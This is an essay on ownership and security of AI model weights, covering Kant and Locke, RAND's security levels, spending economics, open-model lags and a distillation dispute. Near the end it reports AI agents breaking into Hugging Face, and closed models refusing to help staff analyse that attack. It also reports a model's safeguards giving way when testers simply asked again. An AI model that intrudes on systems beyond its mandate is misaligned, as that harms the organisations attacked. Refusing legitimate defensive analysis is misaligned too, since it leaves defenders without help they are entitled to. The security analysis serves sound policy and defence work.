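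Private law has a similar problem with newcomers. Slenzok and Trzcionka compare someone who rejects an established convention to a driver who insists on keeping left where everyone else keeps right. They would allow others to punish him for breaking his duty to enter a lawful condition, which is Kant's premise. They and Kant therefore both accept forcing people to follow rules they never agreed to, but disagree about whether a single authority has to make those rules. Slenzok and Trzcionka accept that conceptual analysis alone cannot settle this disagreement. The historical examples of private order give them some support, but mostly among people who needed one another's trade or goodwill.

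### Weights on a server and copies elsewhere

None of these writers discusses model weights, so applying their arguments to weights involves some guesswork about what they would accept.

A company with guards in front of its servers physically possesses the weights. An intruder who pushes past the guards commits a wrong against their bodies, and Kant would let them use force to resist, even without a state. Kant also thought that a claim to land extends as far as the claimant can defend it, and that a country's coastal waters extend as far as its cannon can fire. By analogy, the company's provisional possession extends as far as its security does.

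A hacker who copies the file from another continent touches nobody. The company can say that he has wronged it only by claiming that the servers belong to it even when no employee is near them. That is already a claim to intelligible possession, but it is still about particular machines, much like the claim Tan's cyclist makes about the bicycle.

The company needs a much broader claim once a copy is elsewhere. Suppose the hacker gives the file to someone who runs it on his own chips. This person uses his own property, and the company's copy works as well as before. To forbid him, the company must claim a say over what everyone does with their own computers. That would place a new duty on everyone, of the kind that Kant thinks only public law can create. Contracts would not create this duty, because an employee's promise of secrecy does not bind a stranger who gets the file from him.

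Kant's argument may not even give the company a provisional right over copies. He thinks things must be ownable because they would otherwise be beyond lawful use. But any number of people can run the same weights at once, so weights without an owner would still be usable. Companies might then spend less on training them, which is a serious concern, but Kant's argument doesn't rely on it. He also limits property in the strict sense to physical objects, which would include the drive but not the numbers stored on it.

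Kant thought it wrong to print a book without permission because the publisher then addresses the public in the author's name without a mandate. This reason does not apply to someone who quietly runs stolen weights, because he does not speak in the company's name.

Without a court, people would also struggle to agree on what the company's right covers. The company might claim only exact copies, or also compressed versions, versions that someone else has trained further, and models made by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Honest people could disagree about each of these, and examining the files would not settle who was right.

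Even a court can do less for the company whose weights are copied than for the cyclist whose bicycle is taken. In Ripstein's account, public institutions assure people of their property by making a wrongdoer return what he took, or its value, and give up his gains. A court can have the bicycle returned. If weights are copied, it can award damages and order the copies deleted, but some may survive.

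### What labour gives the maker of a model

Locke's theory looks better for the company. Its engineers did a lot of work, and Locke counts a servant's labour as his master's. He also thought that people who have enough left for themselves should not meddle with what someone else has improved, because they would be after "the benefit of another's pains". This fairly describes someone who copies weights, so Locke can explain why copying might be wrong even though the company still has its own copy.

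A model also depends on the labour of the people whose writing the company used to train it. Unlike the wild acorns in Locke's example, books and articles are already products of labour. If labour gives people a right over every copy of what they make, including copies on other people's machines, the writers had that right too, and the company needed their permission to copy whatever they had not given away. If labour gives no such right, the company cannot object on that ground when others copy its weights. Kant's argument raises a similar difficulty, since anyone who tells others to leave his things alone accepts the same duty towards theirs.

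The company might answer that its model learned from the texts without keeping them, as a student learns from library books. If so, it still has a claim against someone who copies the weights exactly, because an exact copy keeps everything. Its claim against a rival who distils the model becomes weaker, because the rival can also say that his model only learned from the original model's outputs.

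Even if the writers have no complaint, it is unclear how much ownership the company's labour gives it. Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has wasted his juice. Unlike the person in Nozick's example, a company that adds its work to an enormous body of other people's writing produces something useful, but Locke gives no rule for dividing the result among everyone who contributed.

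The "enough and as good" condition seems easy to meet, since training on a text leaves it available for others to train on. Locke made the same point about a man who drinks from a river and leaves the whole river for the next person. But someone who copies the weights also leaves the company with as much as it had before. If taking without loss excuses the company's use of the texts, it partly excuses the copier too. Locke could still object that the copier benefits from work he did not do, but writers can make the same objection to the company.

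The condition could become harder to meet if one company's exclusive possession of a very capable model left other people worse off. The company could reply that the model would not exist without its work. That is a good answer to a customer who wants cheaper access, but not to someone whose livelihood or safety the company can now threaten with the model. Locke does not say how to weigh such harms against the maker's claim, and the company could hardly judge its own case impartially.

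### Public law and private owners

If Kant is right, the company needs public law before strangers have a duty to leave copies alone. That law could still make a private company the owner, as it does with land. Ripstein argues that property does not become a tool of public policy just because acquisition needs public authorisation. He thinks a public authority may set some land aside, for example as a nature reserve, and regulate how people record their claims. But he thinks it must not forbid private acquisition altogether, because people need things of their own to pursue their purposes.

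By analogy, a state could reserve an especially dangerous class of models for itself without abolishing private property. It would need a reason specific to those models, such as the harm they could do, and Kant's account of title does not provide one.

A government does not gain title to weights merely by being able to seize them. Officials who copied them without legal authority would be imposing their own will, much as a thief does. Slenzok and Trzcionka would reply that the law makes little difference, since Kant calls the sovereign the "supreme proprietor", and nobody under such a proprietor really owns anything. By that argument, a parliament that can change land law would own the farms. It does not, and farmers can hold it to the existing law until it changes that law.

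A company that bases its title on public law can no longer say, as a follower of Locke could, that it owned the weights before any law made them its property and that lawmakers may only protect that ownership. On the strong reading of provisional possession, lawmakers have wide discretion over how far the company's right extends and what duties come with it, while on the weak reading they must respect more of what it already held. Title under one country's law may also have little force abroad. Kant thought that rights remain provisional until states themselves live under a common law, so a foreign government with a copy of the weights could deny that it ever had a duty to leave them alone.

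## What companies can defend on their own

A foreign government that denies it has any duty to leave a company's weights alone will copy them if it can. Whether the company can prevent this without its own government's help depends on which attackers its defences can stop and how much it is willing to spend on them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) groups attackers into five classes by their money, skill, staff and existing infrastructure, and defines a security level (SL) for each class. Defences at a given level should also stop all the weaker classes.

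| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person trying his luck |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Ransomware gangs |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Lapsus$, a hacking group that stole data from NVIDIA and source code from Microsoft |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A state for which the company is a low priority |
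| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A leading state determined to get the weights |

Most of these examples come from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by Jeffrey Ladish. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI, and was an early member of Anthropic's security team.

The definitions provide less assurance at the highest level. A system at SL3 or SL4 will "likely" stop the attackers specified for its level, but an SL5 system can only "plausibly" be claimed to stop most of them.

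RAND based its scale on expert judgement. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. For each method, the experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed in a single operation against a technology company with ordinary security. RAND put each defence in the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the method that the defence blocks.

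The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. According to a passage from RAND's report quoted in *Implications of the AI security gap*, some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The list of SL5 measures may therefore be longer than necessary, or still too short.

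RAND also assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. It warns that companies' weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

The classes may shift as AI improves. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 9.7 months in 2022 and ten hours now. If criminals can use AI to do what only states could do in 2024, a company may drop a security level even if its defenses haven't changed.

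### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out in more detail what the highest level would require. The draft was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. It plans for an attack by about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They would work for years, spend up to $1 billion and use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

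The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so, but is not asking them to adopt it now. The first version of the standard therefore covers only the measures that take years to prepare.

Under the draft, a company develops and runs its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay in smaller enclaves within that network, each in a single building, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so thieves could not remove the weights quickly even if every other defence failed. At one megabit per second, for example, a two-terabyte file would take about six months to transfer.

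The long lead times come mainly from buildings and chips. A company has to build sites that block electronic eavesdropping and persuade chip makers to include security features while they are still designing a chip. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current AI chips fall short, partly because their makers do not try to protect them against physical attack.

These rules suit a company that uses its best models mainly for its own research. A company that sells access has to connect the weights to its customers. In a May talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) treated it as an open question whether a company could still run a model for users at SL5.

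Thiergart and colleagues single out staff vetting as a task for which companies may need the state's help. A company can have employees fill in a private version of the form that Americans complete for a security clearance, interview them and their references, and monitor their work. But it can check their answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. The task force considers its scheme the strongest that private companies could feasibly run, but doubts that it is enough. It suggests that companies may have to work under classified contracts, exchange information with the government or seek new legal powers.

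Secure buildings are a less clear case. The draft borrows from the American government's specifications for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, but lets the company's own security chief certify the result. A company could in principle build such a site by itself, but Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report, doubts in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that any will. He thinks no existing facility can both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against a leading state. He estimates that suitable data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the government own them and operate them with private partners.

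Companies also lack intelligence agencies' knowledge of what foreign hackers are planning. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share classified warnings with them, and Nevo wants faster security clearances so that key employees can read such warnings.

Government help would not solve every problem. Nobody yet has a reliable way to detect training data that a skilled attacker has tampered with, and the task force does not know whether encrypted long-distance lines between sites can withstand an attack by a leading state.

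Thiergart said in her talk that SL5, unlike SL4 and the levels below it, will require industry and government to work together. If she is right, the security claim is true only of attacks by a leading state that makes stealing the weights a priority, and not of attacks by criminals or many routine state operations. That leading state may still be the attacker that matters most.

### Where companies stand

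Public estimates of the companies' security are guesses by people who know the industry. In February 2024, Ladish, who had left Anthropic two years earlier, put most laboratories between SL2 and SL3, which he called an informed guess. In May 2025, Thiergart thought that most were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that others were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026 but does not explain how it reached that estimate.

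The three estimates suggest slow progress, but none comes from a published audit, and they are not fully independent. Ladish, for example, had discussed the subject with RAND's researchers. A single figure for a company also leaves out differences among its defenses. According to the 2026 essay, Anthropic already allows only approved programs to run on some systems, which is an SL4 measure, and its limits on outgoing traffic come close to meeting another SL4 measure.

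Estimates of the distance to SL5 are more pessimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that the best current practice does not reach SL5. It thinks companies are unlikely to get there before AI can automate much of AI research. *Implications of the AI security gap* estimates that companies are at least several years away from even a reduced version of SL5.

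Recent incidents suggest that ordinary mistakes are still a problem. In March 2026, Anthropic revealed information about its Mythos Preview model too early because of a misconfigured publishing system, and later that month it exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview itself. None of these reports describes a theft of weights, but they show lapses that did not require the skills of a foreign intelligence service, at a company that publishes more about its security than most.

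### What companies have promised

Most published security commitments leave companies considerable freedom. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, counts 11 company policies that address the security of weights. The count includes any policy that mentions the subject, regardless of how strong the protection is.

Anthropic has set out its plans in the most detail. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends security of roughly SL4 across the industry, but it does not promise to reach that level alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections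 would set the pace".

Anthropic describes its own plans in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which it updated on 19 October 2026. Its main security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. It also wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and to have AI check them for signs of theft or sabotage. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it cannot guarantee a particular level of protection against future attackers.

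The roadmap also shows Anthropic's uncertainty about the most demanding measures. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less on the corresponding physical security. Anthropic also thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027, several months before the target date for its main security goal.

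OpenAI's framework requires additional safeguards during development for any model that has reached, or that the company expects to reach, its "Critical" capability level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits OpenAI with covering models used only internally, but finds few details about the safeguards. Nevo criticised Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for recommending only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Google recommended about SL4 for systems that could do AI research with almost no human involvement.

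### Why a company may defend too little

Nevo gives two reasons why companies may spend less on security than the public needs. The first is that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that do not. The second is that much of the harm from an attack falls on people outside the company. For example, if a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model for use in a war, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer.

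In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model that shows how much the second reason could matter. A company chooses how much to spend on security, z, and spending lowers the chance of a breach. In one version, the chance is:

p(z) = v / (αz + 1)

Here v is the chance of a breach if the company spends nothing, and α measures how well the spending works. The company wants to minimise its expected loss plus its spending. If a breach would cost it L, that total is vL / (αz + 1) + z, which is lowest when:

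z = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

If the result is negative, the company does best to spend nothing.

Suppose that v is 0.1 and α is 0.01 per million dollars, so that the first $100 million spent halves the risk. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion, its best choice is to spend about $216 million, which leaves a 3.2% risk. If the total loss to society, including the company's, is $100 billion, the best amount for society is $900 million, which leaves a 1% risk.

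These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured v or α for model weights, and the losses could be much larger or smaller. The table adds a case in which spending is only a tenth as effective, as it might be against attacks by a leading state.

| Effectiveness of spending (α, per $1 million) | Loss taken into account | Best spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Company's own, $10 billion | $216 million | 3.2% |
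| 0.01 | Society's, $100 billion | $900 million | 1% |
| 0.001 | Company's own, $10 billion | Nothing | 10% |
| 0.001 | Society's, $100 billion | $2.16 billion | 3.2% |

In the first case, raising spending from $216 million to $900 million would cost the company $684 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $216 million. Society's expected loss would fall by about $2.16 billion. In the second case, the company has no reason to buy any protection against a leading state, although society would benefit from more than $2 billion of such protection.

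In 2015, Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to include losses borne by others. They found that counting those losses raises the best level of security spending by at most about 37% of the expected loss to others. The increase in spending that can be justified is therefore limited, even when the public stakes are very large.

The $10 billion figure may be far too low for what a company could lose. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion a month earlier, so a theft that destroyed a quarter of either company's value would cost its owners far more. A company with more to lose spends more on security. But in this version of the model, a company that bears a tenth of the total loss still accepts about 3.2 times as much risk as society would want, however large the total is,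 as long as it spends anything. The gap closes only if the company's share of the loss grows, and could widen as models become more dangerous to the public.

The formula also assumes that each extra dollar buys a little more safety. But a company may get almost no protection against a leading state until it has paid for new buildings and specially designed chips. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget. He thought existing incentives could bring companies to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but not to SL5.

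### Many attackers and several holders

A low risk from each attacker can add up to a high risk over several years. Suppose that ten attackers each make one independent attempt a year and that each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The company then has an 82% chance of keeping exclusive possession of its weights for one year and a 55% chance of keeping it for three. To have a 90% chance over three years, it would have to reduce each attempt's chance of success to about 0.35%.

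RAND makes the same point about its own scores, which cover single operations. Real attempts are not fully independent. If they all depend on the same few weaknesses, the chance of resisting all of them is higher than 55%, because a company that stops one attempt will probably stop the rest. But attackers can also learn from failure and try again.

The public faces a further risk when several companies hold similar models, because a thief needs to steal only one. Suppose three companies face yearly theft risks of 1%, 3% and 20%. The chance that all three keep their weights for a year is about 77%. Eliminating the most careful company's risk would raise that chance to only 78%, while cutting the least careful company's risk to 3% would raise it to 93%.

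Attackers who can tell which company is the easiest to rob will also concentrate on it, so the group is roughly as safe as its weakest member. Careful companies' spending still protects their own models and trade secrets, but it does little to keep the shared capabilities away from thieves, so they have less reason to spend on the public's behalf. Anthropic's refusal to commit unilaterally to SL4 follows from similar reasoning, although it also has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

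### Governments lose secrets too

Governments also have a poor security record. RAND names several American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. It cites 2017 press reports on secrets leaked from the National Security Agency and on Central Intelligence Agency hacking tools that WikiLeaks had obtained.

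Ladish describes two thefts that he attributes to China. In one, hackers took plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost the United States more than $50 billion. They entered through less secure contractors and worked their way to others, so the safety of a government secret depended on the private companies that shared it. In the other, hackers stole 22 million records from the government's Office of Personnel Management, along with many fingerprints.

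The personnel theft exposed a risk of government vetting. Officials ask applicants for clearances about debts, relationships and foreign contacts because a spy could use them for blackmail. The government stored the answers in one place, which gave foreign spies a valuable target. A company that copies the method will create a smaller file of the same kind and may be less able to protect it.

These cases show that government protection can fail, but not that companies protect secrets better. Governments hold many more secrets that rival states want, and the public hears about failures more often than successes. RAND's list of severe breaches also includes Google and Microsoft. A fair comparison would require knowing how often similar attackers succeed against governments and companies, and nobody outside the intelligence services is likely to have that data. Several national security experts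 told RAND that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Governments may also be too slow. Thiergart, who wants more public involvement, said that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry. Many of the industry's technical staff are not American citizens, and she thought that strict separation of information between teams would make research prohibitively slow. She also doubted that engineers would move to remote sites next to the data centres. A company under such rules might be more secure but fall behind competitors that ignored them.

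The state's clearest advantages are in vetting, intelligence and testing defences with methods that private firms cannot legally or practically use. A company can benefit from all of these while keeping the weights. If the government took its own copy, thieves would have a second target. With an independent 3% yearly risk of theft at each site, the chance of at least one theft in a year would rise from 3% to 5.9%, unless the government's involvement also made the company's site much safer.

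### Subsidies, shared services and standards

A government that wants better security without taking over the weights can pay for it, supply some of it or require it.

Subsidies address the gap between private and public losses. In the first Gordon-Loeb example, the company would choose to spend $900 million only if the government paid 90 cents of each extra dollar. If the government paid that share only on spending above $216 million, its bill would be about $616 million, and society's expected loss would fall by $2.16 billion. But officials would have to know how much the company would have spent anyway, and the company has an incentive to understate that amount. Thiergart suggested rewards that would cost the treasury less, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a certain level of security.

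Money alone cannot buy a company access to government files or classified warnings, so the government has to provide some help directly. Nevo proposes that American intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command stage quarterly practice attacks on important AI systems and require quick repairs. He would also have public agencies fund research on secure hardware that every company could use, so that none has to pay to develop it alone.

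Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and other fields to rank possible measures. The experts considered a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems the most important, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. A company could contribute to information sharing, but only a state can credibly carry out the deterrence strategy.

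Shared services increase the risk that the government will copy the weights, because agencies that test a company's defences learn where those defences are weak. A company that fears its own government might prefer a subsidy and private testers, even though their tests would be weaker.

Subsidies and services do little if the least careful company declines them. Mandatory standards can bind that company too, and they protect careful companies from rivals that would gain by cutting corners. Anthropic's policy suggests the same solution, with third parties judging whether each developer's case for safety is good enough. It also suggests that developers under such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights.

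Lawmakers would first need to know what to require. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models, and finds that none was designed for such sites. For example, the standards do not sufficiently cover checkpoints, which are copies of a model that a company saves during training. A thief could use a checkpoint in much the same way as the finished weights. Companies therefore treat their sites as ordinary data centres or improvise. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific rules to existing standards, as the SL5 draft does.

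A poor standard could be worse than none if companies spent their money on passing inspections instead of on security. Even a good standard may require too little. RAND suggests this has happened with American critical infrastructure, where existing requirements have not reliably kept foreign states out. Requiring SL5 would be premature while the standard is an early draft and companies cannot yet buy the necessary chips. A legal minimum near SL3, with a schedule for moving to SL4, would be easier to justify on present evidence, because the leading companies have probably reached SL3 and know many of the steps towards SL4.

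National standards also apply only within the country that sets them. If a foreign company holds a similar model behind weaker defences, thieves can steal that one instead. For this reason, Anthropic asks countries to harmonise their rules, but a government that expects to gain from lax security abroad has little incentive to agree.

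## How long exclusive possession lasts

A company can keep its weights secret for years, yet outsiders may have an equally good model within months. An ability, such as finding flaws in software, stays exclusive only while nobody else has a model that can do the same. Rivals can gain the ability without obtaining the weights by working out the methods themselves, learning them from people who know them, or training their own models on the company's outputs. Once one of these rivals publishes its weights, anyone with enough hardware has the ability too.

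### How far open models trail closed ones

The delay between a closed model and an open-weight model of similar quality is a rough measure of how long an ability stays out of general reach. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score per model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it identified the best open-weight model and the last date on which no model, open or closed, had been significantly better. The average lag was four months.

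That figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times on resampled test results and counted an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

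Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public ones, and companies do not always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside hosts, which may run them badly.

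*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber skills. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. In one 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

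AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used only a few networks, none with active defenders. It also did not try to maximise the open models' performance. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and its results do not predict how soon open models will match them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, from October 2026, of a six-to-seven-month lag on cyber tests. The two organisations use different tests, so this does not show that the lag has grown.

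A company that keeps improving its models can stay ahead for years, even though it has each ability to itself for only a few months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already had 60. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Other closed developers often catch up sooner. In April 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on Epoch's list were within about three points of one another.

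### Why know-how is hard to contain

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that learns these methods can make up for having fewer chips.

The most valuable methods can be easy to steal. Copying a large weight file takes hours, but participants in RAND's workshop said that an overheard phone call could give away the idea behind the transformer, the design underlying modern language models. Developers also have to share methods with many of the engineers who apply them, and outsiders can infer some methods from a product's behaviour. For example, the first models that reasoned at length before answering showed competitors that the approach worked.

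RAND's main remedy is to divide information so that few employees know the whole method. That slows research, which depends on people discussing their results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that protecting know-how probably reduces productivity more than protecting weights does, and that the strictest measures might require government help.

Stolen know-how is also useful for longer than a stolen model. Suppose a rival had learned early how to train models on human ratings of their answers, a method that made chatbots much more usable. It could have improved every model it trained afterwards, though it would still have needed chips, data and skilled staff to train them. But some methods lose their value within weeks because other developers discover them independently.

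Rivals may not need to steal anything to make progress. According to *GLM-5.3*, an Interconnects newsletter article on Z.ai's next model, the simplest explanation for the company's progress is that it is very good at its work. The first model in the series dates from March 2021. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) likewise attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's January 2025 R1 model mainly to a change in the company's own training method.

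### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts and stores the answers. The student then reads each prompt and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce its total error:

error = −[ln P(w₁) + ln P(w₂) + … + ln P(wₙ)]

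Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and P is the probability the student assigned to each one in advance. A token given a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the error, while one given 50% adds only 0.7. With training on many answers, the student learns to respond as the teacher would, even to prompts the teacher never received.

In distillation, a student model learns only what it can from a teacher model's answers. It never receives the teacher's weights and may have a quite different design, but it needs considerable ability to learn from difficult answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

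A company that sells access to a model can ban suspicious accounts or hide part of the model's reasoning. But Fedasiuk argues that nobody could enforce a complete ban on distillation (training another model on the first one's answers), because any customer can turn answers into training data. To keep an ability entirely to itself, a company would have to stop selling access and lose the income that pays for the next model.

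### The dispute over Kimi K3

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 fake accounts, and attributed more than 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about such attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

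The American government joined the dispute after Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in mid-July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, and threatened sanctions. On 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. He alleged that the company had built an internal platform that switched between several means of access to avoid detection, and that it had obtained advanced NVIDIA chips, which fall under American export controls.

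Kratsios said that the government had information to support this, but his post did not include it. Shen (2026) reported the next day, in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, that researchers objected to the lack of evidence. The public evidence was circumstantial. In a widely shared screenshot, K3 called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude. But such text is common on the internet, and K3 calling itself Claude does not show which Claude model wrote the text or whether anyone at Moonshot used fake accounts to get it.

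The timing counts against the charge that K3's abilities came mainly from Fable. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, noted that some experts doubted this because so little time had passed between the two launches. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally by April or May. Even if that is true, Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training.

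Moonshot AI had denied earlier rumours the day before Kratsios's post. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, said that K3's gains came from original technical work and that it was not a distilled copy of an existing model. He credited a new training algorithm, which he said makes 20 trillion tokens of data as useful as 40 trillion, and changes to how the model handles long texts and passes information between its layers. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. But Huang's denial and a weaker form of the accusation can both be true, since a company can design its own model and also train it partly on a rival's answers.

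The number of exchanges does not show how much distillation helped. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges in Anthropic's February complaint contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 3.4 billion tokens, or about 0.02% of Huang's 20 trillion. But a small set of good examples can help a lot late in training, when developers teach a model to reason or use tools. Fedasiuk thinks that ending distillation would slow Chinese developers but not stop them. He wants the government to punish fraud, such as the use of fake accounts, but not restrict distillation itself.

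### For and against an exclusive holder

Some people think nobody, public or private, should have exclusive possession of the best models, partly because customers then depend on an operator who can change the model, withdraw it or refuse a request. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, closed models' safeguards made them refuse to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. The staff used GLM-5.2 on their own servers instead.

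Price is another reason, because any company with servers can offer an open model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though that model did not get as far. Researchers also benefit, because some safety research requires direct access to the weights. If many people can run and modify a model, its developer has less power over those who rely on it.

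The main objection to releasing weights openly is that nobody can recall a dangerous model or keep users from removing its safeguards. The safeguards may also be weak already. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but it usually complied when the testers asked again. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of six releases.

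Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, thinks this overstates the benefit, because criminals can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. His objection is strongest just after a new ability appears. If defenders can repair most of the weaknesses within a few months, the objection supports delaying open releases. It supports a permanent ban only on abilities that can't be defended against well, and a ban in one country would not prevent publication in another.

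Open models also reduce dependence less than their supporters hope. Most companies cannot afford to run the largest ones themselves, and developers have no obligation to publish the next version. Many of the leading open models come from China, and users cannot reliably check them for hidden instructions. However, the Manhattan Institute knows of no public evidence that any state has planted such instructions in a Chinese model. Open releases spread progress, but Ball objects that they reduce the return on frontier research. If he is right, they could slow that progress.

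### Trading antitrust relief for open releases

American AI companies have asked Congress to exempt them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats, including theft and distillation. As a compromise, the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, proposes granting the exemption only to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Somewhat like a patent, this arrangement would give companies exclusive possession of an ability for a known time, and public help in return for eventual disclosure.

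The institute admits that the released models would have to be better than Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property, and that few models may meet all three conditions. The best Chinese open models have been measured at about half a year behind closed models, so an American release could beat them only with abilities that closed models reached more recently, which the companies are still selling. The exemption may also be worth little to companies that already exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum. Evaluators can test a model only with the methods available at the time, but users can keep modifying it for years after release.

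### What protection is worth when a lead lasts months

If rivals will match a model in five months, a thief who takes its weights after one month gains at most a four-month head start over them. Suppose that being ahead earns the company an extra $1 billion a month. The theft then costs the company up to $4 billion, well below the $10 billion loss in the earlier example of Gordon and Loeb's model. With the other assumptions unchanged, the company's optimal security spending falls from $216 million to $100 million, and it accepts a 5% risk of theft instead of 3.2%. This estimate understates the value of security that also protects later models, since a thief with lasting access could steal each new version.

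The public has a different interest in the lag. AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before others get similar abilities without safeguards. If someone steals the weights, defenders lose that time against the thief, who may be the most dangerous user. Four months may be enough to repair a widely used program but not to replace old equipment in hospitals or power stations.

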